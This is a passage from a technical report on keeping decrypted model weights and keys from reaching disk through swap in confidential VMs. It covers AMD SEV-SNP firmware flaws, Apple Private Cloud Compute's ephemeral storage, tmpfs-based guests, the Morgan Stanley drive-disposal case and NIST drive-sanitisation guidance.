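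With 64 random bits, the chance of at least one repeat among n pages is about 1 − e^(−n²/2⁶⁵). For 2³² pages, or 4.3 billion, this is 39%. A malicious host can reach that number without a huge guest by swapping the same pages out and in repeatedly, which would take five days at 10,000 pages per second. With 96 random bits, reaching the same chance at that rate would take about 900 years.

AMD couldn't lengthen the IV because of limits in the specification and the hardware. The reviewers thought deriving each IV from the page's contents would be too complex, so AMD replaced the random number with a counter. A 64-bit counter doesn't repeat until the firmware has swapped out 2⁶⁴ pages. Under the 2025 specification, the firmware returns an error before the counter can overflow.

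The same review found a leak in an older command that prepares a guest's memory for transfer to another machine. The firmware decrypted guest memory into a scratch buffer, encrypted it again, and computed a tag. A bug let the host request a tag over more bytes than the firmware had just encrypted, so the tag also covered data left in the buffer by an earlier command. The reviewers placed one unknown byte next to 15 known ones and tried the 256 possible values until the tag matched. They repeated this byte by byte until they had recovered the victim's entire memory.

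That command was part of the first version of SEV, which AMD never designed to withstand a malicious host. But SEV-SNP's swap command also decrypts pages inside the firmware, so a similar bug in that command could be just as serious.

AMD (2022) published fixes for the flaws found in reviews with Google, Microsoft and Oracle. A model's owner can check that a machine has the fixed firmware, because the secure processor signs attestation reports with a key that depends on the firmware's version, and old firmware can't produce the key for a newer version. The key server should therefore require a minimum version and raise it after each new flaw. This is especially important when the flaw affects attestation itself. *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with Fabricked* (Uko) describes one that let malicious hosts forge reports. AMD has issued patches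 for it.

The owner can also rule out this kind of swapping by setting PAGE_SWAP_DISABLE, a flag that newer firmware supports, in the SEV-SNP guest's policy. Nobody can change that policy after launch. Lendacky (2025) patched KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, to accept the flag (*KVM: SEV: Add known supported SEV-SNP policy bits*) and noted that KVM needed no other changes to support it. The January 2025 specification still lists the flag's bit as reserved, so machines with older firmware can't offer it.

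### What Linux does today

Linux doesn't appear to use AMD's swap commands. KVM keeps confidential guests' private memory in RAM instead. The patches in *[PATCH v12 00/29] Add AMD Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP) Hypervisor Support* use guest_memfd, a type of memory that Linux 6.8 introduced for such guests. The host's kernel treats these pages as unevictable, so it never swaps them out. For guests that use the older versions of SEV, KVM pins ordinary memory.

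Bounce buffers are different because they are ordinary shared memory. The host can swap them, but it can already read them anyway.

TDX, Intel's equivalent of SEV-SNP, has no comparable swap operation. Its trusted software can move a page to another physical address or encrypt pages for transfer to another machine. If the host simply removes a page, the contents are lost, and the guest has to accept an empty page in its place. Linux uses guest_memfd for TDX guests too.

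A host that runs confidential VMs on Linux therefore needs enough physical memory for all the private pages its guests are using. This costs the provider money, and it means AMD's swap firmware matters less in practice than the guest's own swap.

### When the guest swaps

Suppose a loader inside a confidential VM has decrypted a model into its heap, and the guest runs short of memory. If the guest has an ordinary swap partition on its virtual disk, the following happens:

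1. The guest's kernel chooses an idle anonymous page, perhaps one that holds weights or the model key, and assigns it a place in swap.
2. The virtual disk can't read the guest's private memory, so the kernel copies the page into a bounce buffer. The processor decrypts the page as the kernel reads it. The copy stays in plaintext because the bounce buffer is shared with the host.
3. The kernel notifies the host that the buffer is ready.
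4. A program on the host, such as QEMU, reads the buffer and writes its contents to the file that serves as the guest's disk.
5. The host's kernel writes the data to a physical drive.

Memory encryption works throughout, but it covers only private memory, and the kernel has copied the page out of that memory. Encrypting the host's drive doesn't help because the host already has the plaintext by the fourth step.

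The guest is also vulnerable when it reads the page back. Its kernel copies whatever the host puts in the bounce buffer into private memory and cannot check that the data matches what it wrote to swap. A malicious host could change a program's data and perhaps take control of the program, for instance by altering a stored address that the program later jumps to. The host could then make the program reveal keys that had never been in swap.

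### A guest that can't swap

The simplest defence is to run the guest without swap. The model's owner also needs the attestation report to show this, so that the key server releases the key only to a guest that can't swap.

As Cohen and colleagues explain, the attestation report covers the code and data that the host loaded into the guest at launch. For a Linux guest, this is commonly the firmware and hashes of the kernel, initial file system and kernel command line. The rest of the system can be on a read-only disk protected by dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks each block against a tree of hashes. If the measured command line includes the tree's root hash, the report indirectly covers every file on that disk.

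The owner can then remove swap in two places:

- **The kernel.** The owner can build it without the option CONFIG_SWAP. The system call that turns swap on then fails, even for root. Linux's hibernation code depends on the same option, so this removes hibernation too.
- **The start-up configuration.** The image should have no swap entries in /etc/fstab and no systemd swap units. The command line should also include `systemd.gpt_auto=0`, which stops systemd from searching for partitions to activate.

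The second step matters most when the owner uses a distribution's standard kernel, which normally supports swap. systemd's search for swap partitions left Ubuntu laptops with plaintext swap, and it could be more dangerous in a confidential VM, where the host controls the disk. dm-verity checks the contents of a partition but not the disk's partition table, so a malicious host could add a swap partition to the system disk and wait for systemd to activate it. The attestation report would look normal because every measured file would be unchanged. A kernel without swap support prevents this attack.

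The owner calculates the expected measurement from these files and gives it to the key server. SEV-SNP can also enforce the measurement before the guest runs. The owner signs a block of data containing the expected measurement and policy, and the host supplies it at launch. If either doesn't match the guest's, AMD's firmware doesn't complete the launch.

The key server should also check the policy's debug setting. If the policy allows debugging, the host can have the firmware decrypt the guest's pages, so removing swap adds little protection.

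### What can change after the measurement

An attestation report describes how a guest started, so it doesn't reveal later changes. If the kernel supports swap, any process with full administrator rights can create a swap file on a writable disk and turn it on. An attacker could do this, as could a privileged container or an administrator trying to stop a server from crashing.

Building the kernel without swap prevents such mistakes, but it doesn't stop a malicious root user, who can read the model server's memory and write it to the disk directly. Root may also be able to switch to a kernel with swap support using kexec, which starts a new kernel from the running one. Lockdown doesn't fully prevent this, because it allows kernels with an accepted signature, which could include a distribution's standard one. The owner should therefore leave out kexec as well, and give full administrator rights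 to as few programs as possible.

Platform flaws can also invalidate an attestation report after it is issued. Cohen and colleagues found that a malicious host could overwrite part of a running SEV-SNP guest's records and probably turn debugging on. With debugging on, the host could ask the firmware for decrypted memory, even though the guest's attestation report had shown a restricted policy. AMD has fixed this flaw.

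An administrator can check a running guest in several ways:

- On a kernel built without swap, the file /proc/swaps doesn't exist. On other kernels, it should contain only a heading.
- The SwapTotal line in /proc/meminfo should be zero.
- The pswpout line in /proc/vmstat counts the pages that the kernel has swapped out since it started. It should also be zero, and unlike the other two it reveals swap that someone turned on and then off again.

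These checks are most useful if the measured start-up program runs them just before it requests the model key, and stops if any fails. The guest can include the results in an attestation report, which has room for 64 bytes of the guest's own data. But the secure processor doesn't verify that data, so the results are only as trustworthy as the software that produced them. Someone could also turn on swap after the checks have run.

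### The cost of having no swap

Without swap, a guest needs enough memory for its peak demand, which for a model server often comes during loading. Zhu and colleagues' loader peaked at about 181 GiB, three times what the same model needed unencrypted. The guest also needs memory for its operating system and for bounce buffers, for which Linux normally reserves 6% of the guest's memory, up to 1 GB.

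If the loader frees its extra copies afterwards, about 120 GiB sits idle. On an ordinary host, the hypervisor could move it to its own swap. A Linux host can't do this with a confidential VM, so the owner may pay for that memory for as long as the guest runs, unless the guest can return it to the host.

If the guest runs out of memory, the kernel kills a program, usually the one using the most. On a model server this is probably the loader or the inference program. It then has to start again, and may fail at the same point each time if nothing else has changed. Killing the program doesn't put plaintext on the disk, and the kernel doesn't write a core dump for a program it kills this way.

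A loader that decrypted one tensor at a time, sent it to the GPU and then reused the memory would avoid much of the problem. It might need only a few gigabytes for the largest tensors instead of 181 GiB.

zram offers some extra room without using the disk, because it keeps compressed pages in the guest's encrypted memory. However, it needs a kernel with swap support, so the owner has to give up the strongest guarantee against disk swap. It also does little for model weights, which don't compress well.

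### Encrypted swap against a hostile host

The guest could instead encrypt its swap with dm-crypt and a volatile key. dm-crypt encrypts each page in private memory before the kernel copies it to the bounce buffer, so the host receives only ciphertext. The key stays in the guest's memory, where the host can't read it. The guest should generate the key with the processor's random number generator, since the host may control other sources of randomness.

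This works well against a host that only reads the disk. But Provos designed encrypted swap to protect data from someone who reads the disk later, and the host of a confidential VM can change the disk's contents while the guest is using it.

dm-crypt normally uses AES-XTS, as BitLocker does, so the guest can't detect it if the host scrambles a block or restores an old one. CrashXTS showed that random damage in the right place can be enough to leak a key, and restoring old data can be dangerous too.

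Suppose a server in the guest encrypts its replies with AES-GCM and uses a counter for the IVs. The kernel swaps out the page that holds the counter, and the host replaces the page with an older copy. When the kernel reads the page back, the counter is lower, so the server reuses IVs. Anyone who recorded its replies could then attack them the way Google's reviewers described for AMD's swapped pages.

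The host would need some luck to do this. dm-crypt ciphertext decrypts correctly only at the disk location it was written to, and Linux may put the same page in a different location each time it swaps it out. Restoring an old block would therefore usually bring back data from an unrelated page and probably crash the program. The host also can't see which page holds the counter. However, it can keep every version of every block and try repeatedly, and a small swap area makes it more likely that a page returns to the same location.

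Linux can combine dm-crypt with dm-integrity, which stores an authentication tag for each sector. The guest then detects when the host has altered a sector or replaced it with one copied from elsewhere on the disk. By default, dm-integrity writes data twice so that it can recover from a power failure. Swap doesn't need to survive a power failure, so an administrator can turn this off. The tags are on the same disk as the data, so the host can still restore an old sector along with its old tag.

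| | Host evicts a page with AMD's firmware | Guest uses plain swap | Guest uses dm-crypt | Guest uses dm-crypt and dm-integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the host can read | Ciphertext | Plaintext | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |
| The host alters a page | Firmware rejects it | Guest accepts it | Guest accepts it, partly scrambled | Guest rejects it |
| The host restores an old page | Firmware rejects it | Guest accepts it | Guest accepts it | Guest accepts it |

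To reject old pages, the guest would need a record of the latest version of each one, in memory that the host can't change. AMD's firmware and SGX both keep such records. For an 8 GB swap area, a 16-byte tag per page would take about 31 MB of the guest's memory. Keeping the record is much easier for swap than for ordinary files, because swap is useless after a restart and the guest can lose the record along with the key. The guest still needs its files after a restart, so it would have to store their record somewhere the host couldn't roll back. dm-crypt and dm-integrity don't keep such a record.

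Even then, the host could see when the guest swaps and which disk locations it uses. Most model servers are better off without swap. Encrypted swap suits a guest whose memory needs are hard to predict and whose owner worries mainly about a stolen drive or a host that reads data without altering it.

### What cloud machines do by default

Linux images from the large cloud providers generally have no swap, mainly because network disks are slow and providers charge for them. The owner of a confidential VM should still check, because the guest may include software that can add swap.

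On Azure, for example, many Linux images include the Azure Linux agent, a program that runs as root and sets up the machine. The agent creates a swap file on the temporary disk, a drive inside the physical host, if an administrator changes two defaults in its configuration file: `ResourceDisk.EnableSwap`, which is off, and the swap file size, which is zero. `ResourceDisk.EnableSwapEncryption` is also off by default and works only on FreeBSD, so a Linux administrator who wants encrypted swap has to set it up separately.

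Windows machines on Azure are more exposed. If they have a temporary disk, Windows normally puts its page file there. Microsoft's overview of its confidential VMs warns that the host may be able to read this file if the disk isn't encrypted. The confidential VM can encrypt the temporary disk itself, but the customer has to turn this feature on.

Azure also offers encryption at host, which covers the temporary disks of ordinary virtual machines. The host does the encrypting, so this protects the data on a drive removed from the data centre but doesn't keep a confidential VM's swap secret from the host.

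## Apple Private Cloud Compute and SNPGuard: storage lost at restart

An administrator may miss one of the settings that could add swap to a guest. Two systems depend less on finding them all. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which runs AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac, encrypts its writable storage with keys that disappear at every restart. A research system built on SNPGuard, an open-source tool for starting and attesting SEV-SNP guests, keeps the guest's writable directories in memory.

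### A new key at every start

PCC began in 2024 on servers, called nodes, that Apple built around its own chips. A node has to decrypt each request so that the model can read the prompt. *Private Cloud Compute*, the Apple post that introduced the design, promises that nodes delete a user's data after sending the response. Apple also wanted the data to be deleted even if a programming error unintentionally saved it, for example in a log or temporary file.

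The Secure Enclave, a separate processor inside Apple's chips that manages keys, protects against such errors. At every restart it generates new random keys for the node's data volume, and it never saves them. A restart therefore makes everything the node wrote to that volume unreadable, whereas a volatile swap key does this only for swap.

On ordinary Apple devices, the Secure Enclave keeps file keys away from the main processor. According to Apple, the Enclave passes them in wrapped form to a hardware AES engine, which decrypts files as the device reads them from storage. An iPhone has to keep its keys so that its owner's files remain readable after a restart, but a PCC node can discard its keys because it has no user files to preserve.

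A patent application, *Ephemeral Data Storage*, shows how such a volume could work. StorageNewsletter lists the patent next to another one assigned to Apple. In one version that *Ephemeral Data Storage* (2022) describes, the machine goes through these steps when it starts:

1. A random number generator inside the Secure Enclave produces the key material, which stays in the enclave's own volatile memory.
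2. The start-up software creates a new, empty volume on the drive.
3. The enclave derives an encryption key and gives it to the storage controller.
4. The controller encrypts data on its way to the drive and decrypts it on the way back.

In this version, the main processor never handles the key, so a copy of main memory would not contain it, whereas dm-crypt normally keeps the key in kernel memory. The application covers many variants and doesn't prove that PCC uses this one.

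The application lists swap as one use for such a volume. Apple's post about PCC doesn't mention swap. If nodes swap to the data volume, the old pages become unreadable at the next restart, along with everything else on it. But macOS keeps its swap files on a separate volume, so a researcher would have to check where PCC puts them, if it uses swap at all.

Until it restarts, a node can still decrypt what it has written, and so could an attacker who took control of it. Apple tries to prevent this by excluding remote shells and debugging tools from the nodes. Only logs and measurements that Apple has defined in advance can leave a node.

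### Memory between requests

The inference program deletes each request's data when the request finishes. Apple also periodically recycles the address spaces that handle user data, which limits how long a copy the program failed to delete can stay in its memory. Such a copy could still survive several requests before the address space is recycled.

The security company Trail of Bits pointed out in *PCC* (2024) that the promise to retain nothing can hold for inference but not for training, because a trained model retains some information from its training data.

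Newer features deliberately keep some data between requests. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, captured a contents page of Apple's security guide that lists a "Multi-Turn Agent" with "bounded cross-request state". This agent handles conversations over a persistent connection. While a user thinks about the next message, the earlier part of the conversation may sit idle in memory, so it is a likely candidate for swap.

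### Model files

PCC gives its code and model files the same integrity protection as the Signed System Volume, the read-only part of macOS that holds the operating system. macOS checks files on that volume against a signed tree of hashes, so it detects any change when it reads them. The same check should stop a PCC node from loading an altered model.

However, hashes don't hide the weights, and the secrecy promises in Apple's post are about users' data. Apple has less need to encrypt its weights in its own data centres, where it controls the model and the machines.

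### What outsiders can check

Apple records a measurement of every PCC software release in a public, append-only log. A user's device encrypts its request only for nodes whose attested measurements match a release in the log. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of the log entry or when the relevant updates become available, whichever is sooner. A release may therefore handle requests for some weeks before researchers can examine it.

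Researchers can then start the release in a virtual machine on their own Mac, as Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* explains. The virtual machine includes a simulated Secure Enclave, and researchers can modify and debug the software. They can check that the start-up code requests new volume keys, look for code that saves those keys, and check whether the system turns on swap. They test inference with demonstration models.

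Apple has also released source code for several components, including one that filters logs to prevent accidental disclosures, according to SecurityWeek. Apple offers rewards of $50,000 to $1 million for serious flaws.

A simulated Secure Enclave can't show that the real chip behaves correctly. In *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026), a question session for developers, Apple's engineers said that a restart always wipes the data volume and that attestation proves it. This slightly overstates what attestation proves. It shows which software a node is running, but to conclude that the old keys are gone, a user also has to trust that the chip generates them at random, keeps no other copy and reports its measurements accurately. Apple designs the chip and certifies each node, although an outside observer monitors part of that process. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an alternative for ordinary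 server hardware, calls Apple's guarantees questionable because the operator and the root of trust are essentially the same party.

Apple's newest nodes partly address this objection. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some requests would run on Google Cloud, using Intel's TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. Attestation on these nodes uses at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for components that could leak user data. Apple also includes the host's software in what it must verify, whereas the design of an ordinary confidential VM assumes the host is an attacker.

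But these machines don't have Apple's Secure Enclave to discard a volume's keys. The announcement repeats the promise of stateless computation without explaining what happens to the machines' disks. It describes two measures that limit what a memory leak could expose. Apple replaces the shared inference software after a short time, and it keeps the attested keys in a separate confidential VM. If the inference software's memory reached a disk, it should not contain those keys, but it could contain users' prompts.

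### Writable directories in memory

In *End-to-End Confidentiality with SEV-SNP Leveraging In-Memory Storage*, Brescia, Colonnelli and colleagues (2025) sought to avoid the overhead of encrypting a guest's whole disk. They noted that SEV-SNP already encrypts the guest's memory, so files kept in a tmpfs need no second layer of encryption.

SNPGuard can start a guest in two ways. It can encrypt the disk with LUKS, the standard Linux disk encryption format, and give the guest the disk key after attestation. Or it can leave the disk unencrypted but read-only, check its integrity at startup, and put `/home`, `/etc`, `/var` and `/tmp` in tmpfs. The researchers extended the read-only mode so that the owner can set the size of each tmpfs when launching the guest. Previously, changing a size required rebuilding the start-up image.

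They also added support for Docker, a program that runs software in containers. Docker stores its images and the containers' changes under `/var`, so a program in a container can write where it likes and the data still goes to the tmpfs. A complete job works like this:

1. The owner launches the guest, which saves its attestation report in `/etc`.
2. The owner retrieves the report and checks it.
3. The owner sends the data and the instructions for building the container over SSH, an encrypted connection.
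4. The guest builds the container and runs it.
5. The owner copies the results back and shuts the guest down, which destroys everything in the tmpfs.

The host can read the system disk, so the owner must not put plaintext secrets there.

Brescia and colleagues conclude that data in the tmpfs is never stored on a persistent device. This is true only if the guest has no swap or mounts the tmpfs with noswap, an option their Linux 6.9 guests support. The read-only system disk has no room for a swap file, but the guest could still activate swap on another partition or disk.

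### How much faster it was

The researchers compared three SEV-SNP guests that differed only in their storage. One used tmpfs, one a LUKS-encrypted disk and one an unencrypted disk. Each guest had 32 GiB of memory and ran on a host with 66 GiB. The table shows how much faster the guest with tmpfs was.

| Test | Compared with LUKS | Compared with an unencrypted disk |
|---|---|---|
| Small reads | About 13 times as fast | About 5 times as fast |
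| Small writes | About 70 times as fast | About 20 times as fast |
| Compressing 10 GB of video clips | 6% | 3% |
| Decompressing them | 21% | 10% |
| Database, half reads and half updates | 22% | 10% |
| Database, reads only | 41% | 32% |

The first two rows come from fio, a program that measures storage speed. It used 4 KB blocks and bypassed the page cache, so every small request went to the virtual disk. These figures imply that LUKS alone made the disk two to four times slower. The other gains are much smaller because real programs spend much of their time computing or reading from the page cache. The researchers report an average gain of 20% over LUKS in such programs.

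These results come from one machine, with three runs of each compression and database test. They probably overstate the benefit of tmpfs for a model server, because its advantage in fio shrank with larger blocks and a loader typically reads a few huge files from beginning to end. Once the server has loaded the weights, storage speed hardly matters until the next restart.

### Memory for a 140 GB model

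A 140 GB model takes about 130 GiB, four times the memory of each test guest and twice that of the host. The server also needs a loaded copy of the weights, and how much memory that adds depends on the loader.

| Where the plaintext file is | How the program loads it | Memory for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| tmpfs | Copies it into its own memory | 280 GB |
| tmpfs | Maps it and uses it in place | 140 GB |
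| tmpfs | Sends it to the GPUs in small pieces, then deletes the file | 140 GB while loading, then almost none |
| Disk encrypted with a volatile key | Copies it into its own memory | 140 GB, plus page cache that the kernel can drop |

Mapping a file in tmpfs saves so much memory because its contents are already in RAM and the program uses the same physical pages. PyTorch's standard loading function copies the weights, so it would need the full 280 GB.

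The owner may also send the model encrypted. If the guest stores the ciphertext in tmpfs, decrypts it to a second file and then loads a copy, peak memory use reaches 420 GB. The owner can avoid this by putting the ciphertext on the read-only disk, where the host can read it without learning anything about the weights. Building the model into the Docker image would add another copy under `/var`.

Linux limits a tmpfs to half of physical memory by default, so the file would not fit in a tmpfs on a machine with 256 GB. If the owner raises the limit and memory then runs out, the kernel can kill the inference program. This frees the program's heap but not the file in the tmpfs, so the shortage may return as soon as the program restarts.

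Brescia and colleagues acknowledge that rented memory costs more than disk space, and that a failed job has to start from the beginning because the guest saves no checkpoints. If a model server's only copy of the weights was in the tmpfs, they have to be sent again after a restart, which takes about two minutes for 140 GB at 10 gigabits per second.

For a server that needs the model as a file, a disk with a volatile key, as in PCC, therefore uses fewer resources. At 2 GB per second, it adds about 70 seconds to each start but saves up to 140 GB of memory. In a confidential VM, however, the host could scramble the file or restore old blocks, which SEV-SNP prevents for files in memory. If the loader can decrypt the model directly into its own memory or send it to the GPUs piece by piece, it needs no plaintext file.

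### What other services promise

Other inference services also call themselves stateless or promise that secrets disappear, but these promises can apply to different things.

Google Cloud's *confidential ai model serving* describes a design for serving models on confidential VMs in which each new container generates a key pair. In this design, the private key never leaves the container and is lost when the container terminates. Someone who recorded encrypted requests could not decrypt them later unless the guest's kernel had written the key to unencrypted swap.

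Tinfoil (2026) runs customers' models and programs in confidential VMs with up to eight GPUs. Tinfoil explains in its documentation that AI inference can easily be stateless because it typically retains no information between requests. This explanation covers the application but not the kernel beneath it, so a customer would still need to check whether the guest's attested software uses swap.

Erasing storage at restart also doesn't protect a request that reaches a compromised machine. Trail of Bits reviewed Meta's Private Processing, which WhatsApp uses for AI features, and found a flaw that could let a malicious server identify users by giving each one a different encryption key. The LessWrong essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* describes this finding and explains how an operator that can identify a user could also send that user's requests to a compromised node. An attacker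 there could copy the prompt while the model was processing it, before a restart destroyed the storage key.

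## Retired drives and what remains on them

When Apple retires a PCC node, the data volume is already unreadable because its key disappeared at the last restart. On most other servers, a removed drive may still hold any plaintext that the kernel wrote to swap or a temporary file. Whether a stranger can read that plaintext depends on how the owner disposes of the drive.

### Morgan Stanley's data centres

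In 2016 the US bank Morgan Stanley decommissioned two data centres, in Poughkeepsie, New York, and Columbus, Ohio. Drives with readable customer data ended up on an internet auction site. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated. Their orders concern customer records, not swap or model weights, but they show in detail how a large company can lose control of its drives.

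According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2022), Morgan Stanley's brokerage firm hired a moving and storage company with no experience in destroying data. The movers handled about 4,900 devices, including 53 disk arrays with about 1,000 hard drives in total. Many of the devices stored no data, but some held unencrypted customer records. The movers also took about 8,000 backup tapes.

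The contract named a specialist firm that would wipe the drives and resell them. At first the firm did so, and logged each device in a database that Morgan Stanley could read but did not monitor. The movers soon stopped using the specialist and sold unwiped drives to another company, which resold them believing they had already been wiped. That company issued certificates confirming only that it had taken possession of the devices. The movers forwarded these as certificates of destruction and charged for wiping that never took place. Morgan Stanley paid without reviewing the certificates.

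Morgan Stanley Smith Barney learned in October 2017 that some of its retired drives still held readable data, when an IT consultant in Oklahoma wrote that he had bought them online. In June 2021 the firm obtained another 14 drives, 13 of which together held at least 140,000 pieces of personal information. Most of the drives were still missing when the SEC issued its order against the firm.

An array splits data across its drives, so reading whole files requires most of the drives, in the right order. Morgan Stanley's policy therefore advised against moving several drives from one array together without secure transport, but the movers shipped whole shelves with the drives in place. Separating the drives would have done little to protect an encryption key, because arrays usually split data into pieces of 64 KB or more, and a 4,096-byte page that holds a key is normally stored whole on one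 drive.

The firm also lost track of devices in its branch offices that stored fragments of recently opened documents, so that staff didn't have to fetch them from a data centre each time. The devices could encrypt their data, but Morgan Stanley did not turn encryption on until 2018. Because of a manufacturer's flaw, they then encrypted only new data. The firm eventually found 42 devices missing, all of which might have held plaintext from before 2018.

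In the OCC's *Consent Order* (2020), two Morgan Stanley banks agreed to pay $60 million. The brokerage firm paid another $35 million in the SEC case. None of the companies admitted or denied the findings.

The OCC criticized the banks partly for having no proper inventory of the customer data on the devices. Even a good inventory would probably have listed databases and documents but not a key that the kernel had moved to swap. The owner of a server that handles keys should therefore assume its drives contain a key unless there is good reason to think otherwise.

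### What buyers find on used drives

The best-known early study of second-hand drives is *Remembrance of Data Passed* (2003), by Simson Garfinkel and Abhi Shelat, then graduate students at MIT. They examined 158 drives from eBay, computer shops, salvage companies and swap meets. Accounting Today's *Your Love Letters on EBay* reports that 74% contained old data that was easy to recover, and 17% still had a working operating system with a user's data. Ferrell, in a column for the computing association USENIX, writes that only 9% had been properly cleaned.

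Garfinkel (2006) said in a talk that students had found thousands of credit card numbers on retired drives, along with financial records, medical information and trade secrets. One drive, from a cash machine in Illinois, held a year of transactions.

Some sellers had tried to clean their drives. A news story, *Even 'Sanitized' Hard Drives Can Hold Sensitive Information*, reports that 129 of the drives worked and 51 of these had been formatted, but 19 of the formatted drives still held recoverable data. The other 32 would then have held none, which is more than Ferrell's figure of 9%, so the two accounts probably define recoverable data differently.

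Formatting fails to erase a drive because it overwrites so little of it. Garfinkel (2004) recalled that staff at a California shop said they sanitised the used drives they sold by running FDISK, which sets up partitions. On a 10 GB drive with about 20 million sectors, FDISK wrote to 2,563 of them, or 0.01%. The FORMAT command wrote to 21,541, or 0.11%. A key in an old swap file would almost certainly have survived both.

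More recent buyers have had similar results. In 2019 Blancco, which sells erasure software, and the data recovery company Ontrack examined 159 drives bought on eBay in the United States, Britain, Germany and Finland, and found sensitive data on 42% of them. Blancco benefits from alarming figures, and the sample is too different from the 2003 one to show a trend. Neither study searched swap for encryption keys, so the percentages don't measure how often a key survives.

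### Why flash keeps old copies

Overwriting works well on a magnetic disk, where new data normally replaces the old data in the same place. A solid-state drive can't overwrite data this way because it must erase flash memory before rewriting it, and it can erase only large blocks, each containing many of the small units it writes.

The drive writes new data to a fresh location and keeps a table that maps the kernel's addresses to physical ones. It marks the old copy as stale and erases it only after moving any live data out of the same block. It also spreads writes across the chips so they wear evenly, and it may copy live data from one block to another without a request from the kernel. One page in swap can therefore leave several copies behind.

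Solid-state drives also have more flash than they offer to the user. A draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of flash and 900 GB of usable space. The other 124 GB could hold 15 copies of an 8 GB swap area, and the kernel has no addresses for that space, so it cannot read or overwrite it. Worn-out blocks that the drive has stopped using can also retain data.

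For *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011), Wei, Grupp and colleagues erased drives in various ways, then read the raw contents of the flash chips with equipment that cost about $1,000.

Every method for erasing a single file left at least 10 MB of a 1,000 MB file behind, according to a summary of the research in *Non-Volatile Systems Laboratory* (2011). On SATA drives, up to about three quarters of the file remained. In another test, the researchers wrote 1,000 small files to a drive and found up to 16 old copies of some of them on the chips. The tools in these tests overwrite only a file's own addresses, and a program that overwrites a swap file or partition has the same limitation.

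Overwriting the entire drive worked better. Two passes were usually enough, but one drive still had about 1% of its data after 20.

Many drives also have a built-in command that erases everything, including the spare flash. Eight of the 12 drives tested claimed to support it. One of the eight encrypted its data, so the researchers couldn't check the result. Of the other seven:

- Four erased the data reliably.
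- Two erased it only if the drive had recently been reset, and otherwise reported a failure.
- One reported success but had erased nothing, and its file system still opened normally.

An administrator who trusted the last drive's reply would have sold it with all its data still on it. In a talk later that year, *Issues and Trends in Reliably Sanitizing Solid State Disks*, Wei (2011) warned that sanitising these drives could give owners a false sense of security. The drives are now old, and many newer ones encrypt everything they store, which makes reading the chips much harder. But the results are still a reason to test a model's erase command before relying on it for a whole fleet.

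### Discard commands

An operating system sends a discard command, called TRIM on SATA drives, to mark data it no longer needs. The command's main purpose is speed, since it lets the drive erase stale data sooner and avoid copying it.

A drive doesn't have to erase data immediately when it receives a discard request, and some drives ignore certain requests. Many return zeros for the discarded data as soon as they accept the request, but the plaintext stays on the chips until the drive erases the block. A laboratory that reads the chips directly might therefore still find the key, even though a buyer who reads the drive normally would see zeros.

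Linux may never send a discard for swap. Many distributions run fstrim once a week, but it discards only free space in mounted file systems. It skips swap partitions, and also swap files, because their space is in use. An administrator can turn on discards for swap separately. The kernel then discards the whole area when swap starts or parts of it as they become free. If swap is on dm-crypt, the administrator also has to allow discards there, because dm-crypt blocks them by default to avoid revealing which parts of the disk are empty.

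### One page, from swap-out to resale

Suppose a model server decrypts its key in January and leaves it in an idle, unlocked page. When the machine runs short of memory in March, the kernel moves the page to swap on a solid-state drive. When the server exits in June, the kernel marks that swap slot as free. In August the kernel writes another program's page to the same slot, but the drive stores the new data elsewhere on its chips. The owner retires the machine in December, overwrites the swap partition with zeros, and sells the drive.

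With plaintext swap, the August write made the key unreachable through ordinary commands, but the March copy may still be on the chips, and the zeros written in December did not affect it. If nothing had reused the address in August and the owner had skipped the zeros, the buyer could have found the key with free software.

**With swap under a volatile key**, every copy on the chips is ciphertext, and its key disappeared when the machine was last switched off.

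If swap is on a volume with a stored key, the copy is also ciphertext, but the key that decrypts it still exists. LUKS, for example, stores the volume's key at the start of the disk, encrypted with a key derived from the passphrase. The owner can destroy this stored key before selling the drive, but doing so is also a write to flash, so an old copy may survive and still open with the passphrase. If someone replaced a weak passphrase with a strong one, a copy from before the change may still open with the weak one.

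With no swap, the kernel can't free the key's page by writing it to disk, so the page stays in memory until June. The drive could still contain the key in a hibernation image, a core dump or a temporary file. It could also contain pages swapped out earlier, if the administrator turned swap off after the machine had been in use for a while.

| Set-up | Copy left on the chips | What a buyer needs to read it |
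|---|---|---|
| Plaintext swap | The key itself | Ordinary commands, or access to the chips if something has overwritten the address |
| Volatile key | Ciphertext | A key lost at power-off |
| Stored key | Ciphertext | The volume's key, or the pass phrase and a copy of the LUKS header |
| No swap | None from swap | A copy that reached the disk another way |

### Clear, purge and destroy

The US standards agency finished the second revision of its guidelines for erasing storage in September 2025. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, replaced a version from 2014. The draft that NIST had published in July sorts the methods by how hard someone would have to work to recover the data:

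- **Clear** covers every address the user can reach, for instance by overwriting it, and protects against simple recovery through the drive's ordinary interface.
- **Purge** makes recovery infeasible even with the best laboratory techniques, but may leave the drive usable. It includes a drive's dedicated erase commands.
- **Destroy** gives the same protection as purge and also makes the drive unusable.

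Zeroing only the swap partition, as in the December example, would not even count as clear. Overwriting the whole drive could count as clear, but on flash it would not count as purge. KillDisk, which sells overwriting software, acknowledges this limitation in its product and plans to add support for the drives' dedicated commands.

The draft also drops some traditional advice. Organisations used to overwrite magnetic disks many times, in some cases with 39 passes, but NIST now recommends against this because the extra passes add very little protection. Degaussing, which erases magnetic disks with a strong magnetic field, is not reliable for flash. NIST also advises against shredding or pulverising drives for all but the least sensitive data, because each fragment now holds more data than it used to. Current flash chips hold roughly 2 GB per square millimetre, so a tiny fragment could contain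 half a million pages. A key can fit in one page, though reading it from a broken chip would be extremely difficult.

For instructions on each type of drive, the final version refers readers to IEEE 2883, an industry standard, or to US National Security Agency specifications. It also gives more attention to whether a manufacturer has implemented its erase commands properly, according to NIST's announcement, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025). Wei and colleagues' seventh drive shows why that matters.

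### When destroying the key is enough

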